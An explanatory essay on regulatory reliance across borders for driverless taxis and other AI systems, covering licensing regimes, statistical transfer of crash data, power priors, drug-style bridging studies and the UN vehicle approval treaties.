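# Can safety evidence gathered in one country license an AI system in another?

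## What a regulator is asked to accept

Safety regulation is mostly national, but the companies that build AI systems sell them across borders. A driverless taxi or a diagnostic program may therefore reach a regulator with another government's approval, test results from a foreign laboratory, or years of accident records from foreign streets. Regulators call it reliance when one authority gives weight to such work in reaching its own decision. Authorities for medicines, aircraft and cars have done this for decades. Regulators now face the same choice for AI systems, as driverless taxi companies with records in American and Chinese cities prepare to operate in Europe and Japan.

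Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers without a driver in San Francisco and other American cities and plans to do the same in London. techUK, a trade association with several members preparing similar services, told the London Assembly's transport committee that international deployment data show 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than the average human driver has. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, the committee's members replied that operators' safety claims rest on studies in US cities and that they "remain unconvinced that this will necessarily translate onto London's complex road network".

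Other cities face the same decision. Waymo has begun preparing a service in Munich (Vimal, 2026, *Waymo enters EU market with Munich robotaxi plans*) and one in Tokyo for 2027 (Leggett, 2026, *Waymo to launch robotaxi service in Japan in 2027*). In each case, a company with permission and driving data from one country asks another country to admit the same product. The granting authority is the regulator that first assessed and approved the product. The receiving authority is the regulator that must now decide whether to admit it based on work done elsewhere.

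### Licences, type approval and self-certification

A licence is legal permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. It covers a particular product for a particular use, usually with conditions, and the issuing authority can withdraw it. A company often needs several at once. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a company that wants to run driverless taxis in Great Britain needs an exemption from the vehicle rules its cars cannot meet, such as the rule against leaving a motor vehicle unattended. It also needs an official listing of the car as capable of driving itself, the ordinary vehicle approval and registration, and a permit to carry passengers. In London, the government can issue the passenger permit only if Transport for London, the city's transport authority, consents.

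The scope of a licence affects what its holder can later use it to prove. London's first robotaxi service, which the British company Wayve runs with Uber, operates under an ordinary private hire licence, so the law requires a human in the driver's seat. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the permit route for driverless services was still unused in September. A good record from Wayve's service would be evidence about cars with a human ready to step in, and a regulator in another country would be wrong to treat it as evidence about driverless cars.

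Countries also differ in when the government checks a vehicle. The European Union uses type approval, in which a government body examines a type of vehicle or component before sale and certifies that it meets set requirements. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 such approvals a year. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that the vehicle complies and the regulator checks afterwards. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not certify vehicles or issue approvals of any kind, according to its description of its compliance office. That office has run its own tests since 1968. The manufacturer must take "reasonable care" before certifying, according to NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, but the law does not require it to run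 the official test. In a notice on novel vehicle designs, NHTSA (2020) confirmed that the test procedures in the federal standards govern the agency's own checks, and that a manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if those procedures cannot be carried out on it.

The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, sums up the contrast as "verify but trust" in Europe against "trust but verify" in America. Each side thinks its own system the tougher one. RDW describes European requirements as stricter, and the council replies that many carmakers find the American standards harder to meet. For a receiving authority the timing counts for more than the strictness. A European approval comes with a government decision and a file of test results behind it. An American car arrives with its maker's declaration, and with whatever the regulator has or has not found since, so at the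 federal level there is no foreign decision to recognise. (Some states, California among them, do issue permits for driverless operation, but those concern service in that state.)

Medical device regulators have faced the same gap. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, describes a regulator that wants to rely on the decisions of a foreign regulator that exempts low-risk devices from registration. It relies on those decisions only for moderate- and high-risk devices, because there is no assessment of the low-risk ones that it could use.

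### Four degrees of reliance

A regulator can lean on foreign work heavily or lightly, and much confusion comes from treating these as one thing.

In the most demanding form, a regulator recognises a foreign decision, treating the approval as valid at home without a new assessment. For example, a country bound by the 1958 Agreement, a UN treaty on vehicle regulations, accepts a headlamp that another member has approved under a UN regulation both apply. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) advises regulators to recognise foreign decisions only if they have evidence that the foreign requirements are enough to satisfy their own.

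A regulator gives up less when it recognises a foreign assessor, because it relies on the assessor's competence but keeps its own standards. The foreign body does the testing or inspecting against the receiving country's rules. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, for instance, an approved auditing organisation audits a manufacturer once, covering the relevant requirements of every participating authority.

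A regulator that accepts foreign data uses the results as evidence but makes the decision itself. Countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, accept one another's chemical test results in this way, so laboratories don't have to repeat a toxicity study for each market. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority goes somewhat further by shortening its review of a medical device that a regulator on its list has already approved. It therefore gives weight to the foreign reviewer's judgement as well as to the results. It can still ask for more information, and it makes the final decision itself.

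The lightest use of foreign evidence is as a warning. Foreign incidents or investigations prompt questions, conditions or a refusal, while foreign success does not count as proof of safety. In November 2026 Waymo temporarily stopped driving on American motorways after a spate of incidents, and Robinson (2026), in *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, immediately asked what that meant for Britain. A British official could ask Waymo the same question without first showing that the incidents would recur on a British motorway. A regulator needs much less proof to ask a question than to grant a permit, because a mistaken permit may lead to a death, while a needless question only causes some delay. A regulator may therefore consistently count a foreign crash against a system without giving it full credit for a crash-free year abroad.

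### The kinds of evidence

Most of these cases involve assessing an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that do all the driving while active, with no human supervising. A driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it and remains legally responsible.

Evaluations and track tests put a system through situations the tester has chosen. In a track test, a dummy pedestrian might move out from behind a parked van. For an AI model such as a chatbot, an evaluation is a structured test of its capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. The great advantage of these tests is that another laboratory can in principle repeat them, but they cover only what the tester thought to include.

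Disengagement data come from trials on public roads. A disengagement happens when the test driver or the system ends automated driving, and developers count disengagements relative to the distance driven. The count depends partly on the software and partly on how readily the test driver takes over.

Crash rates also count events relative to distance driven, and an operator usually compares its own rate with that of human drivers. The 82% figure from techUK is one such comparison. Incident records describe single events, with their circumstances and sometimes their causes, so they are better than crash rates for finding out what went wrong but worse for judging how often things go wrong. The Department for Transport expects an operator in its pilot scheme to send a first notice of a reportable occurrence within 24 hours of learning of it and a report within 30 days. Reportable occurrences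 include collisions and traffic offences.

A safety case combines these into a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British applicants must supply one that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Because the stated use is part of the argument, a safety case written for Phoenix cannot be used unchanged for London, though many of its parts may be reusable.

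### Four questions about transfer

Whatever the evidence, four questions decide how far it carries from one country to another:

1. Is it the same system, including the software version?
2. Are the conditions of use the same?
3. Did the foreign body measure the same thing in the same way?
4. Can the receiving authority trust the source and check it?

Showing that a system is the same as the one approved abroad can be difficult. Brazil's health regulator will shorten its review only for a device that is essentially identical to the one approved abroad, and it compares specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process and the results of safety studies. A car can match its foreign counterpart in every part and still run different software. When RDW approved Tesla's driver assistance system, it cautioned that the European and American software versions are "not comparable one-to-one".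 American driving records for a system of the same name therefore come from a different product, or at least from one whose similarity to the European version someone has to demonstrate. Each software update raises the question of similarity again.

Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work, including roads, weather and speeds, its operational design domain. Peter Ladkin, a researcher on system safety, accepted that Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers holds for the places where the company collected its data. But he pointed out in *Waymo cars coming to London* (2025) that San Francisco is not full of cyclists in the way London is, and he thought it appropriate to worry about the change of environment. Chinese companies entering Europe face the same difficulty. The Chinese firm Momenta opened trial rides in Munich with Uber in November 2026, with a trained safety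 officer in every car. Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026) describes Chinese road data as a foundation for training, after which the cars must still learn to handle Munich's tram tracks, bicycle lanes and right-of-way rules.

An impressive safety figure may not measure what a regulator requires. The techUK figure compares driverless cars with the average human driver, while the British pilot scheme demands a system at least as safe as a "competent and careful" one. The average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so even if a system beats it comfortably, that does not show whether it meets the British threshold. Differences in reporting rules cause a similar problem. The IMDRF imagines one regulator that requires manufacturers to report trends in safety data every year and another that requires a report only when a problem has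 appeared. The absence of a report would mean something different to each regulator. The British scheme does let an applicant offer an assessment other than the listed one, provided that it explains why the listed one is infeasible or inappropriate and how the substitute is equivalent. It is probably right that the company has to make this case.

A regulator's trust in safety evidence depends partly on the interests of whoever supplies it. Operators hold most of the data on their own fleets and want permits. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims before the London Assembly Transport Committee. To check such claims, a regulator may need test protocols or audit reports that contain trade secrets, and seeing them may require an agreement with the granting authority or the manufacturer's permission. Trust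 in a regulator or an inspector also needs renewing. The authorities behind the single audit programme reassess each auditing organisation every year.

Even if the answer to all four questions is yes, two countries may decide differently because they accept different levels of risk. Suppose both agree, on excellent data, that a robotaxi injures people exactly as often as careful drivers do. One government may think that good enough, while another may want half as many injuries before it allows robotaxis on the road. The London committee did find that the public demands more reassurance about driverless vehicles. More driving data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much risk people should have to accept.

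### Why regulators rely, and why they hesitate

The first argument for relying on foreign test results is that repeating a sound test in a second country takes time and money and may reveal nothing new. The OECD estimates that the mutual acceptance of chemical test data saves EUR 309 million a year. It calls this a rare case in which the benefits and costs have been quantified, and in *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* it notes a general lack of such data. The figure is a poor guide to what a developer of driverless cars would save, because chemical testing has had common methods and quality standards to build on.

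Delay can also do harm. If a driverless taxi is safer than the drivers it replaces, each month of repeated testing leaves people on the road with the more dangerous option, and techUK adds that older and disabled Londoners who cannot drive would wait longer for a service that might suit them. This argument is serious, but it assumes that the system is safer in London, which is what the foreign evidence has to establish.

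Regulators have their own reasons to want help from other authorities. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends using other authorities' output wherever possible, so that national staff can concentrate on work foreign agencies can't do for them, such as watching for harm after a product reaches the local market. An agency that spends two years repeating another agency's track tests has fewer people available for this monitoring.

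However, a regulator that recognises another country's approval risks adopting its mistakes. A second independent review sometimes catches what the first one missed, and recognition removes that chance. If ten countries recognise one approval, a single oversight affects all ten. The risk is greater when that approval itself relied on an earlier one, because the whole chain may depend on one real assessment. The IMDRF therefore advises authorities to decide in advance whether they will accept decisions that did not come from a full review.

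Governments also worry about losing control. APACMed (2026), which represents medical device companies in the Asia-Pacific region, reports fears that relying on foreign assessments will dilute national decision-making. It replies that reliance frameworks explicitly leave final responsibility with the national regulator. APACMed's members gain from faster approvals, and its reply is incomplete, because a regulator can do little with that responsibility if it no longer employs anyone able to find fault with a foreign assessment. Requiring local tests can also protect local firms from competition, though officials will rarely give that as the reason. The IMDRF warns regulators that domestic manufacturers may be particularly sensitive to a reliance programme, and advises every authority to keep the power to change or end one.

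## When a result from one place holds in another: the statistics

No two countries have the same roads, weather and drivers, so a receiving authority that insisted on identical conditions of use could never learn from evidence abroad. Statisticians instead ask which results from one place still hold in another when the two differ in known ways.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, gave that question a formal treatment. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result would mislead doctors in New York. But if the treatment works the same way on people of a given age in both cities, researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by the share of New Yorkers in that group. With A for the place of the study and B for the new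 place, the transport formula is:

P_B(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_A(y | do(x), z) × P_B(z)

Here y is the outcome, x the treatment and z the stratum, such as an age group. The term do(x) means that someone imposes the treatment, as in an experiment, instead of observing who chose it. Σ_z adds up the results over all strata. The formula needs a description of B's population but no outcomes from B, so a regulator could apply it before any car had driven there.

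For a driverless car, the treatment is letting the system drive, the outcome is a crash and the stratum is a type of road. Suppose a system has 0.5 crashes per million km on motorways and 3 in cities. In country A, it does 80% of its driving on motorways, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0. In country B, it would do only 30% on motorways, so its rate would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.25. It would crash more than twice as often per kilometre in B, although its rate on each type of road is the same. Human crash rates also depend on the type of road, so the regulator has to reweight the human benchmark as well.

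The weights should reflect the driving the system will do, which may differ greatly from national traffic. A robotaxi company chooses its service area, and its software may route cars around difficult junctions. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple formula fails when the treatment changes the strata, and that the weights must then reflect how common each stratum is in B once the treatment is in use. A company planning to serve only central Munich should therefore give city driving a weight close to 100%, whatever share of German driving takes place on the autobahn.

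### Where reweighting breaks down

The formula needs a result from A for every stratum that occurs in B. If the system never drove on ice in A, its crash rate on ice there is zero crashes divided by zero kilometres, which is undefined. A record from Phoenix, for example, contains almost no data on road conditions like those of a Finnish winter.

A regulator can still work out how much such a gap might matter. Suppose 5% of the driving in B is on ice and the crash rate on all other roads is 2.25 per million km. If the rate on ice is 10, the overall rate rises to about 2.6. If it is 50, the overall rate rises to about 4.6. The regulator can't tell from the foreign record which figure is more likely, and ten more years of driving in the same warm place would not help. It can ask for tests on ice or license the system only for ice-free roads.

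A stratum can also have the same name in both places but different contents, which is harder to notice. In a variant of Pearl and Bareinboim's example, nobody recorded the patients' ages, so the researchers sort them by language skill instead. Language skill doesn't affect how the treatment works, but it is correlated with age, which does. A New Yorker with a given level of skill may be much older than an Angeleno with the same level and respond differently to the treatment, so the result for each skill level no longer carries over.

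"City street" may be a label of this sort. Crashes may depend on the number of cyclists, the width of the lanes or how readily pedestrians step out, all of which vary from city to city. If the system had 5 crashes per million km in B's cities instead of 3, the estimate of 2.25 should have been 3.65. Some medical AI programs have likewise lost accuracy at new hospitals. It helps to use finer strata, such as city streets with heavy bicycle traffic, but each one contains fewer kilometres, so the rates are less certain.

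Reweighting can also create an error. Suppose the two cities have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers learn the language younger. The skill figures then differ, but the unadjusted Los Angeles result is correct for New York. Something similar would happen if country B's statisticians counted fast suburban roads as city streets and country A's did not. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the data can look identical whether or not an adjustment is needed, so deciding whether to adjust requires knowing why the figures differ.

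Researchers can record what they know about the two places in a diagram of causes and effects, marking every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. Leaving the outcome unmarked means claiming that, within each stratum, crashes come about in the same way in both countries. If every variable is marked, the foreign study contributes nothing.

Pearl and Bareinboim also complain that researchers mostly list "threats" to generalising a result and rarely state the assumptions that would permit it, because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism. The debate about robotaxis has the same imbalance. London is different, but that observation is of little practical use. Engineers can test the claim that a particular system detects a cyclist passing on the inside as reliably in London as in San Francisco. A receiving authority should require applicants to write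 down claims like that.

### How much driving a rare event requires

Even when the strata match, the foreign record may be too short. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently of one another at a constant rate r per kilometre. The chance of getting through one kilometre without a fatal crash is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n of them is very nearly e^(−rn). To rule out a rate as high as r with 95% confidence, a regulator needs a clean record so long that a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of producing it. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

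n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads. Its formula is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of failure-free miles needed, C is the confidence level and R is the chance of completing a mile without a failure. For events as rare as road deaths, the two formulas give the same answer. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 442 million km) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

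That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. After a single death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. At the 50% confidence level, which Kalra and Paddock say carmakers sometimes use for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, though few ministers would want to defend so low a standard. Estimating the fatality rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and be involved in about 96 deaths.

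For less serious events, the test distances needed are manageable. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a system's injury rate is no higher.

Suppose a city admits a pilot fleet of 50 cars that each drive 200 km a day, or 3.65 million km a year in total. If the fleet injured nobody, it would take less than two years to show that its injury rate was no higher than the American human rate. Showing the same for deaths would take 121 years without a death. A receiving authority can therefore check injury rates with a local trial, but driving evidence about deaths has to be combined from fleets in several countries. The same calculation applies separately to each set of driving conditions. If 5% of the distance were on ice, the fleet would have to drive twenty times as far to provide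 the same assurance about driving on ice.

### Discounting foreign data

A receiving authority will often have a lot of foreign data of doubtful relevance and a small amount of local data that is clearly relevant. It can use both and give the foreign data less weight.

The usual tool comes from Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a prior distribution (what was known about a quantity before the study) and updates it with the study's data. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced a version called the power prior in 2000. The analyst raises the likelihood of the foreign data (how probable those data would be at each possible crash rate) to a power *a* between 0 and 1. The foreign data are ignored when *a* = 0 and count in full when *a* = 1.

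For crash counts the effect is simple. The likelihood of y crashes in E kilometres at rate r is proportional to r^y × e^(−rE). Raised to the power a, it becomes the likelihood of ay crashes in aE kilometres. So the analyst multiplies both the foreign crashes and the foreign distance by a and adds them to the local figures. With a flat starting prior, the most probable rate is:

(local crashes + a × foreign crashes) / (local distance + a × foreign distance)

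Suppose a system had ten crashes in 100 million km abroad and three in 5 million km at home.

| Weight on foreign data | Crashes counted | Million km counted | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full pooling) | 13 | 105 | 0.124 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 15 | 0.267 |
| 0 (local data only) | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

If the regulator will accept at most 0.3 crashes per million km, the system passes as long as the foreign data are given more than 7.5% of their full weight. People who agree on the thirteen crashes can still disagree about the licence, because the result depends on that weight, which nobody observed.

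Bad luck is a poor explanation for the local crashes, because a system with the foreign rate of 0.1 crashes per million km would have three or more in 5 million km only about 1.4% of the time. Fully pooling the data would hide this warning sign, because the foreign distance is twenty times the local one.

Someone has to choose the weight, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed rules for doing so in drug trials. In a draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the agency asks the sponsor (usually the drug company) to propose how much outside information to borrow, justify it, and fix the details in the trial protocol. It also advises sponsors to discuss such plans with it early. Its criteria would suit driving data well. It asks whether the outside data are reliable, recent and from a similar population, whether the researchers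 measured the outcome in the same way, and whether anything important has changed since. It prefers individual patient records to summaries, because analysts can then adjust for differences. It also wants evidence that the sponsor did not pick only the favourable studies.

The FDA uses children's medicines to illustrate the danger of borrowing too much from outside data. If analysts gave the adult results full weight, those results alone would often meet the usual criteria for success and could outweigh any result from the children's trial. A robotaxi company with 100 million foreign kilometres, all counted at full weight, would likewise pass its local trial before the trial began. The FDA therefore expects sponsors to simulate what result their method would give if the outside data were misleading, including if the drug had no effect in children.

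The weight should be fixed in advance because afterwards everyone knows which weight gives which answer. After the three local crashes, the company has an incentive to judge the foreign data highly relevant, and its opponents have an incentive to judge them worthless. The company can reasonably propose the weight, since it knows its own data best, but the receiving authority should make the final decision. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, defends the approach by arguing that conventional trials also depend on earlier beliefs, for instance in choosing a sample size, and that an explicit prior at least lets others see and dispute them.

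The FDA describes "dynamic" methods, which use the data to set the weight and borrow less when the two sets of results disagree. This protects against a misleading foreign record, though the analyst must still specify how fast the borrowing should fall. Such methods can also discount the foreign record too heavily. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, showed that a standard method of estimating the weight from the data never gives full weight, even if the two datasets match perfectly.

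A recent result gives a formula for the best weight. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, found that the weight which best predicts the local data is:

a = d / (2ND + d)

N is the number of foreign observations, d is the number of quantities the analyst is estimating, and D measures how far the foreign and local processes differ (it is zero if they are the same). The amount of foreign data worth counting is a × N, which never exceeds d / (2D), however large N is.

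Suppose the true crash rate is 0.10 per million km abroad and 0.15 at home. If each million kilometres counts as one observation, the formula values 100 million foreign km at roughly 35 million local ones. A billion foreign km would be worth about 50 million, and the most that any foreign record could be worth is about 53 million. A company therefore can't settle doubts about the relevance of its foreign record by pointing to its size. It would do better to show that the difference between the two places is small.

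The formula requires an estimate of D, which is itself in dispute. Reznik shows that a rough estimate is enough, since doubling the ideal weight makes the predictions only slightly worse. But his criterion measures only predictive accuracy. For a licensing authority, underestimating danger is worse than overestimating it, which is a reason to choose a lower weight than the formula gives.

### Bridging studies

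Drug regulators worked out a practical procedure long before most of this theory existed. For years they often made companies repeat all or much of their foreign research on local patients, in case the medicine acted differently there. In 1998 regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on an alternative through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). Under ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data*, known as E5, a regulator first checks whether the foreign data meet its own requirements. If they do, the only remaining issue is whether the results apply to the local population. If that is in doubt, the company may have to run a bridging study, a limited local study that connects the foreign results to the new population.

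The doubts can come from intrinsic factors, such as patients' genes, age, body weight and liver and kidney condition, or from extrinsic ones, such as climate, diet, smoking, medical practice and the way local doctors run trials. In deciding whether a difference justifies a new study, ICH also considers how sensitive the medicine is. A drug is more likely to behave differently in a new population if a small change in dose has a large effect, or if the body breaks it down with an enzyme that varies genetically. ACE inhibitors, for example, lower blood pressure less on average in Black patients.

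The answers determine the size of the study. A company may need no study if the drug is insensitive and medical practice is similar in both regions. If the drug is sensitive and the populations differ, but medical practice is similar and local doctors know that class of drug, a short study of its measurable effects on the body may be enough. ICH expects a full controlled trial if the right dose is in doubt, medical practice differs or the class of drug is unfamiliar. It also accepts that regulators with little experience of foreign data may ask for a bridging study even when the drug is insensitive.

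A bridging study succeeds if the dose response, safety and efficacy are similar in the new region. If patients there need a different dose but do equally well on it, the regulator can often accept the foreign data with the dose adjusted. If the study fails to confirm safety and efficacy, the company must run further trials. ICH thinks one successful study should suffice in most cases. For serious side effects that occur in around 1% of patients, it says a safety study generally needs about 300 people, which matches 3 / r at that rate.

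Much of this would carry over to automated driving. Intrinsic factors have no exact counterpart, but extrinsic factors would include road layout, weather, traffic law and the habits of other road users. A regulator could ask how sensitive a system is to each. A car that follows lanes by their painted markings is probably more sensitive to a country's road maintenance than one that also uses a detailed map. The local study could then measure things that happen often, such as how much room the car leaves when overtaking bicycles, so the regulator wouldn't have to wait a century for data on deaths. The weak point is that the regulator would still have to rely on evidence from elsewhere to link those measurements to deaths.

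A bridging study comes after the main research, too late to change how the foreign trials measured anything. ICH's *General Principles for Planning and Design of Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2017), known as E17, recommends planning for several regions from the start, with a single trial under one protocol. ICH expects this to become the generally preferred option when a company plans to apply for approval in more than one region. The company consults the regulators while planning the trial so that they can agree on which outcomes to measure and on the main analysis. It divides the patients among regions so that researchers can check whether the treatment effect is consistent, and it may group similar regions together if it says so beforehand.

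ICH treats a region as a stand-in for other causes, often unknown ones. In one of its examples, a drug works better in severe disease, so it looks more effective in a region with sicker patients. Researchers can discover that severity explains the difference only if they recorded it the same way everywhere, which a common protocol ensures. E17 leaves E5 in force, and a region that stays out of the joint trial may still need a bridging study.

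### When the software changes every month

The calculation behind the 275 million miles means "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher on software reliability, put it in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A medicine is the same molecule throughout a trial and in every country, but a developer that issues new driving software every month breaks that assumption with each release.

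Suppose 3,000 cars each drive 300 km a day and receive a software update every month. Together they cover 27 million km between updates. If each version counts as a new system, a month without a death shows only that the fatality rate is below about 11 per 100 million km, which is about sixteen times the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States. The evidence must then be collected again for the next version. A bridging study has the same problem. If it takes six months, the cars will be running software several versions newer than the one studied by the time the results arrive.

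Throwing away the whole record at each update would be excessive, since most of the code and all of the hardware may be unchanged. Analysts could discount data from older versions as they discount foreign data. The software package *hdbayes* (2025) lets them weight each earlier dataset separately, so American driving on last month's version could count for more than American driving from two years ago.

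The weights are hard to justify. With drugs, pharmacologists can often say which enzyme matters and who carries the variant. With a driving system that learned from data, even the developers may not know how retraining has changed its handling of cyclists in the rain, so the length of the change log is a poor measure of how much the system has changed. A receiving authority could instead require the developer to repeat a fixed set of local tests on every release, and decide in advance how far the results may shift before it stops giving weight to the foreign record.

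## Sixty years of recognising vehicle approvals

Under the UN's 1958 Agreement, a manufacturer can have a set of brakes or a seat belt approved in one country and sell it in many others without a second test. The members negotiate the technical rules at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a permanent UN working party that meets three times a year.

### How one approval becomes valid elsewhere

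The system is based on shared rules called UN Regulations. Each covers one subject, such as steering or child seats, and contains the technical requirements, test methods and conditions for approval. Under the treaty's current text (United Nations, 2016), a new Regulation needs a four-fifths majority of the members present and voting. The members then have six months to object, and the Regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. A United Nations notice (2026) opened that period for Regulation No. 185, on automated driving, on 30 July 2026, so it runs until the end of January 2027.

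A country can declare that it will not apply a UN Regulation, and one that already applies it can stop after a year's notice. Countries therefore recognise each other's approvals only under Regulations they have both chosen to apply. They may keep their own national rules, but they must accept a UN approval as an alternative way of meeting them. The EU has gone further and replaced more than 50 of its own directives with UN Regulations, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026).

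Once a Regulation is in force, the manufacturer applies to the approval authority of only one country. That authority appoints a testing organisation, called a technical service, to perform or supervise the tests. If the product comes in several variants, the authority picks the one likely to do worst and records why. When the product passes, the authority issues a certificate and an approval mark that identifies the country, such as E4 for the Netherlands or E11 for the United Kingdom. Every other country applying the Regulation must then admit the product "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking".

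A test on a few samples can't show that the factory will keep making the same product, so before granting approval, the authority checks how the manufacturer controls its production. Afterwards it reviews those controls at least once every three years, and its inspectors may pick products at random for testing.

The receiving authorities have to rely on the granting authority's judgement, on the technical services it chose to run the tests, and on its supervision of a factory that may be on another continent. The treaty gives them some protection by requiring technical services to be competent and free of outside influence, and by having an assessor review their skills at least every three years. But some Regulations allow the manufacturer to serve as the technical service for tests in its own facilities.

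### What a country can do when it disagrees

The treaty has one procedure for disagreements about what a Regulation means and another for products that fail to comply with it.

If an authority must make a significant interpretation of a Regulation before approving a product, it has to tell the other authorities what it proposes and give them 14 days to reply. If a disagreement over interpretation emerges after the approval, the countries concerned first review their test procedures and try to settle it themselves. If they can't, WP.29's specialist groups arbitrate and may propose amending the Regulation.

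For products that fail to comply, Article 4 sets out these steps:

1. A country that finds vehicles or parts which don't match the approved type, or don't meet the Regulation, informs the authority that granted the approval.
2. The granting authority must see that the manufacturer corrects the fault. If the product breaches a technical requirement, the authority must also inform all the other members immediately.
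3. The other members may then ban the sale and use of the product on their territory until the manufacturer has corrected it.
4. If the fault remains after three months, the granting authority must suspend or withdraw the approval. It can extend the deadline by up to three months, unless another country applying the Regulation objects.

A receiving authority also has the right to ask for a copy of all the relevant information behind a decision to grant, refuse or withdraw an approval. This lets a sceptical regulator inspect the evidence without repeating the tests.

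However, Article 4 has a serious gap because it applies only to products that break the rules. A vehicle can meet every requirement of a Regulation and still be dangerous in a way its drafters never considered. Under the treaty, countries can then either amend the Regulation, which takes another vote and another six months, or stop applying it. This rarely matters for headlamps, because engineers have had a century to learn how they fail.

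The members automatically recognise approvals only for products whose tests they have already agreed on, so new technology goes through a more cautious procedure. A country may provisionally approve a product that is incompatible with an existing Regulation, but the approval applies only in its own territory unless other members choose to accept it. To make the approval international, the country must submit test results showing that the product is at least as safe as the Regulation requires, and win a four-fifths vote. Even then, a member that objects can decline to accept it. EU law has its own exemption for new technology, Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, which Tesla has used for its driver assistance system.

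### The 1998 Agreement

The United States and China don't belong to the 1958 Agreement, but they do belong to a second treaty that WP.29 runs, the 1998 Agreement. Members of the 1998 Agreement write global technical regulations, which contain requirements and test methods but no provisions for approval. Each regulation needs a consensus of the members voting. A country that votes in favour must begin the process of turning the regulation into national law but doesn't have to complete it.

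This arrangement suits a country like the United States, which issues no vehicle safety approvals that others could recognise. But it gives manufacturers much less, because a car whose brake test satisfies the Chinese authorities has no right to enter the American market, even if both countries have copied the same global regulation into their laws. Engineers in both countries do measure the same thing in the same way, so a regulator that wants to accept foreign data can at least compare them with its own.

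### Are different rules equally safe?

Countries with different rules could still recognise each other's vehicles if the rules produced equally safe cars. Researchers at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute and SAFER, a Swedish vehicle safety centre, worked with partners in France and Britain to test whether this was true of Europe and the United States. They reported the results in *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) and published the injury analysis in a journal under the same title (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2018). They knew of no earlier published comparison of this kind.

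Crashes in the US differ from those in Europe, so the team followed the same logic as Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula. The American data came from a national sample of crashes between 2007 and 2012. The European data came from detailed investigations in eight countries, which the team weighted to resemble crashes across the EU. The team kept only crashes in which someone was hurt and a vehicle had to be towed, and included only front-seat occupants aged 13 or over in cars from model year 2003 onwards.

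The researchers used these data to build two statistical models of injury risk, one for European cars and one for American cars. Each model predicted the chance of a serious or fatal injury based on factors such as the severity and direction of the impact, the occupant's age and seat belt use. The researchers then applied both models to both sets of crashes to estimate how European cars would have done in American crashes and how American cars would have done in European ones.

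| Crashes | Risk in US vehicles | Risk in EU vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side, United States | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front and side, Europe | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollover, United States | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollover, Europe | 6.7% | 10.3% |

European cars did better in front and side crashes and American cars did better in rollovers, whether the team used European or American crash data. The 2015 report also looked at equipment for avoiding crashes and found that European driver-side mirrors reduced the risk in lane changes, while American cars had better headlamps.

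Which cars are safer overall therefore depends on the mix of crashes. On the central estimates, driving a European car instead of an American one in the United States lowers risk by 1.2 percentage points in a front or side crash and raises it by 5.7 points in a rollover. American cars would be safer overall if rollovers made up more than about 17% of the crashes. With the European figures, the threshold is about 26%.

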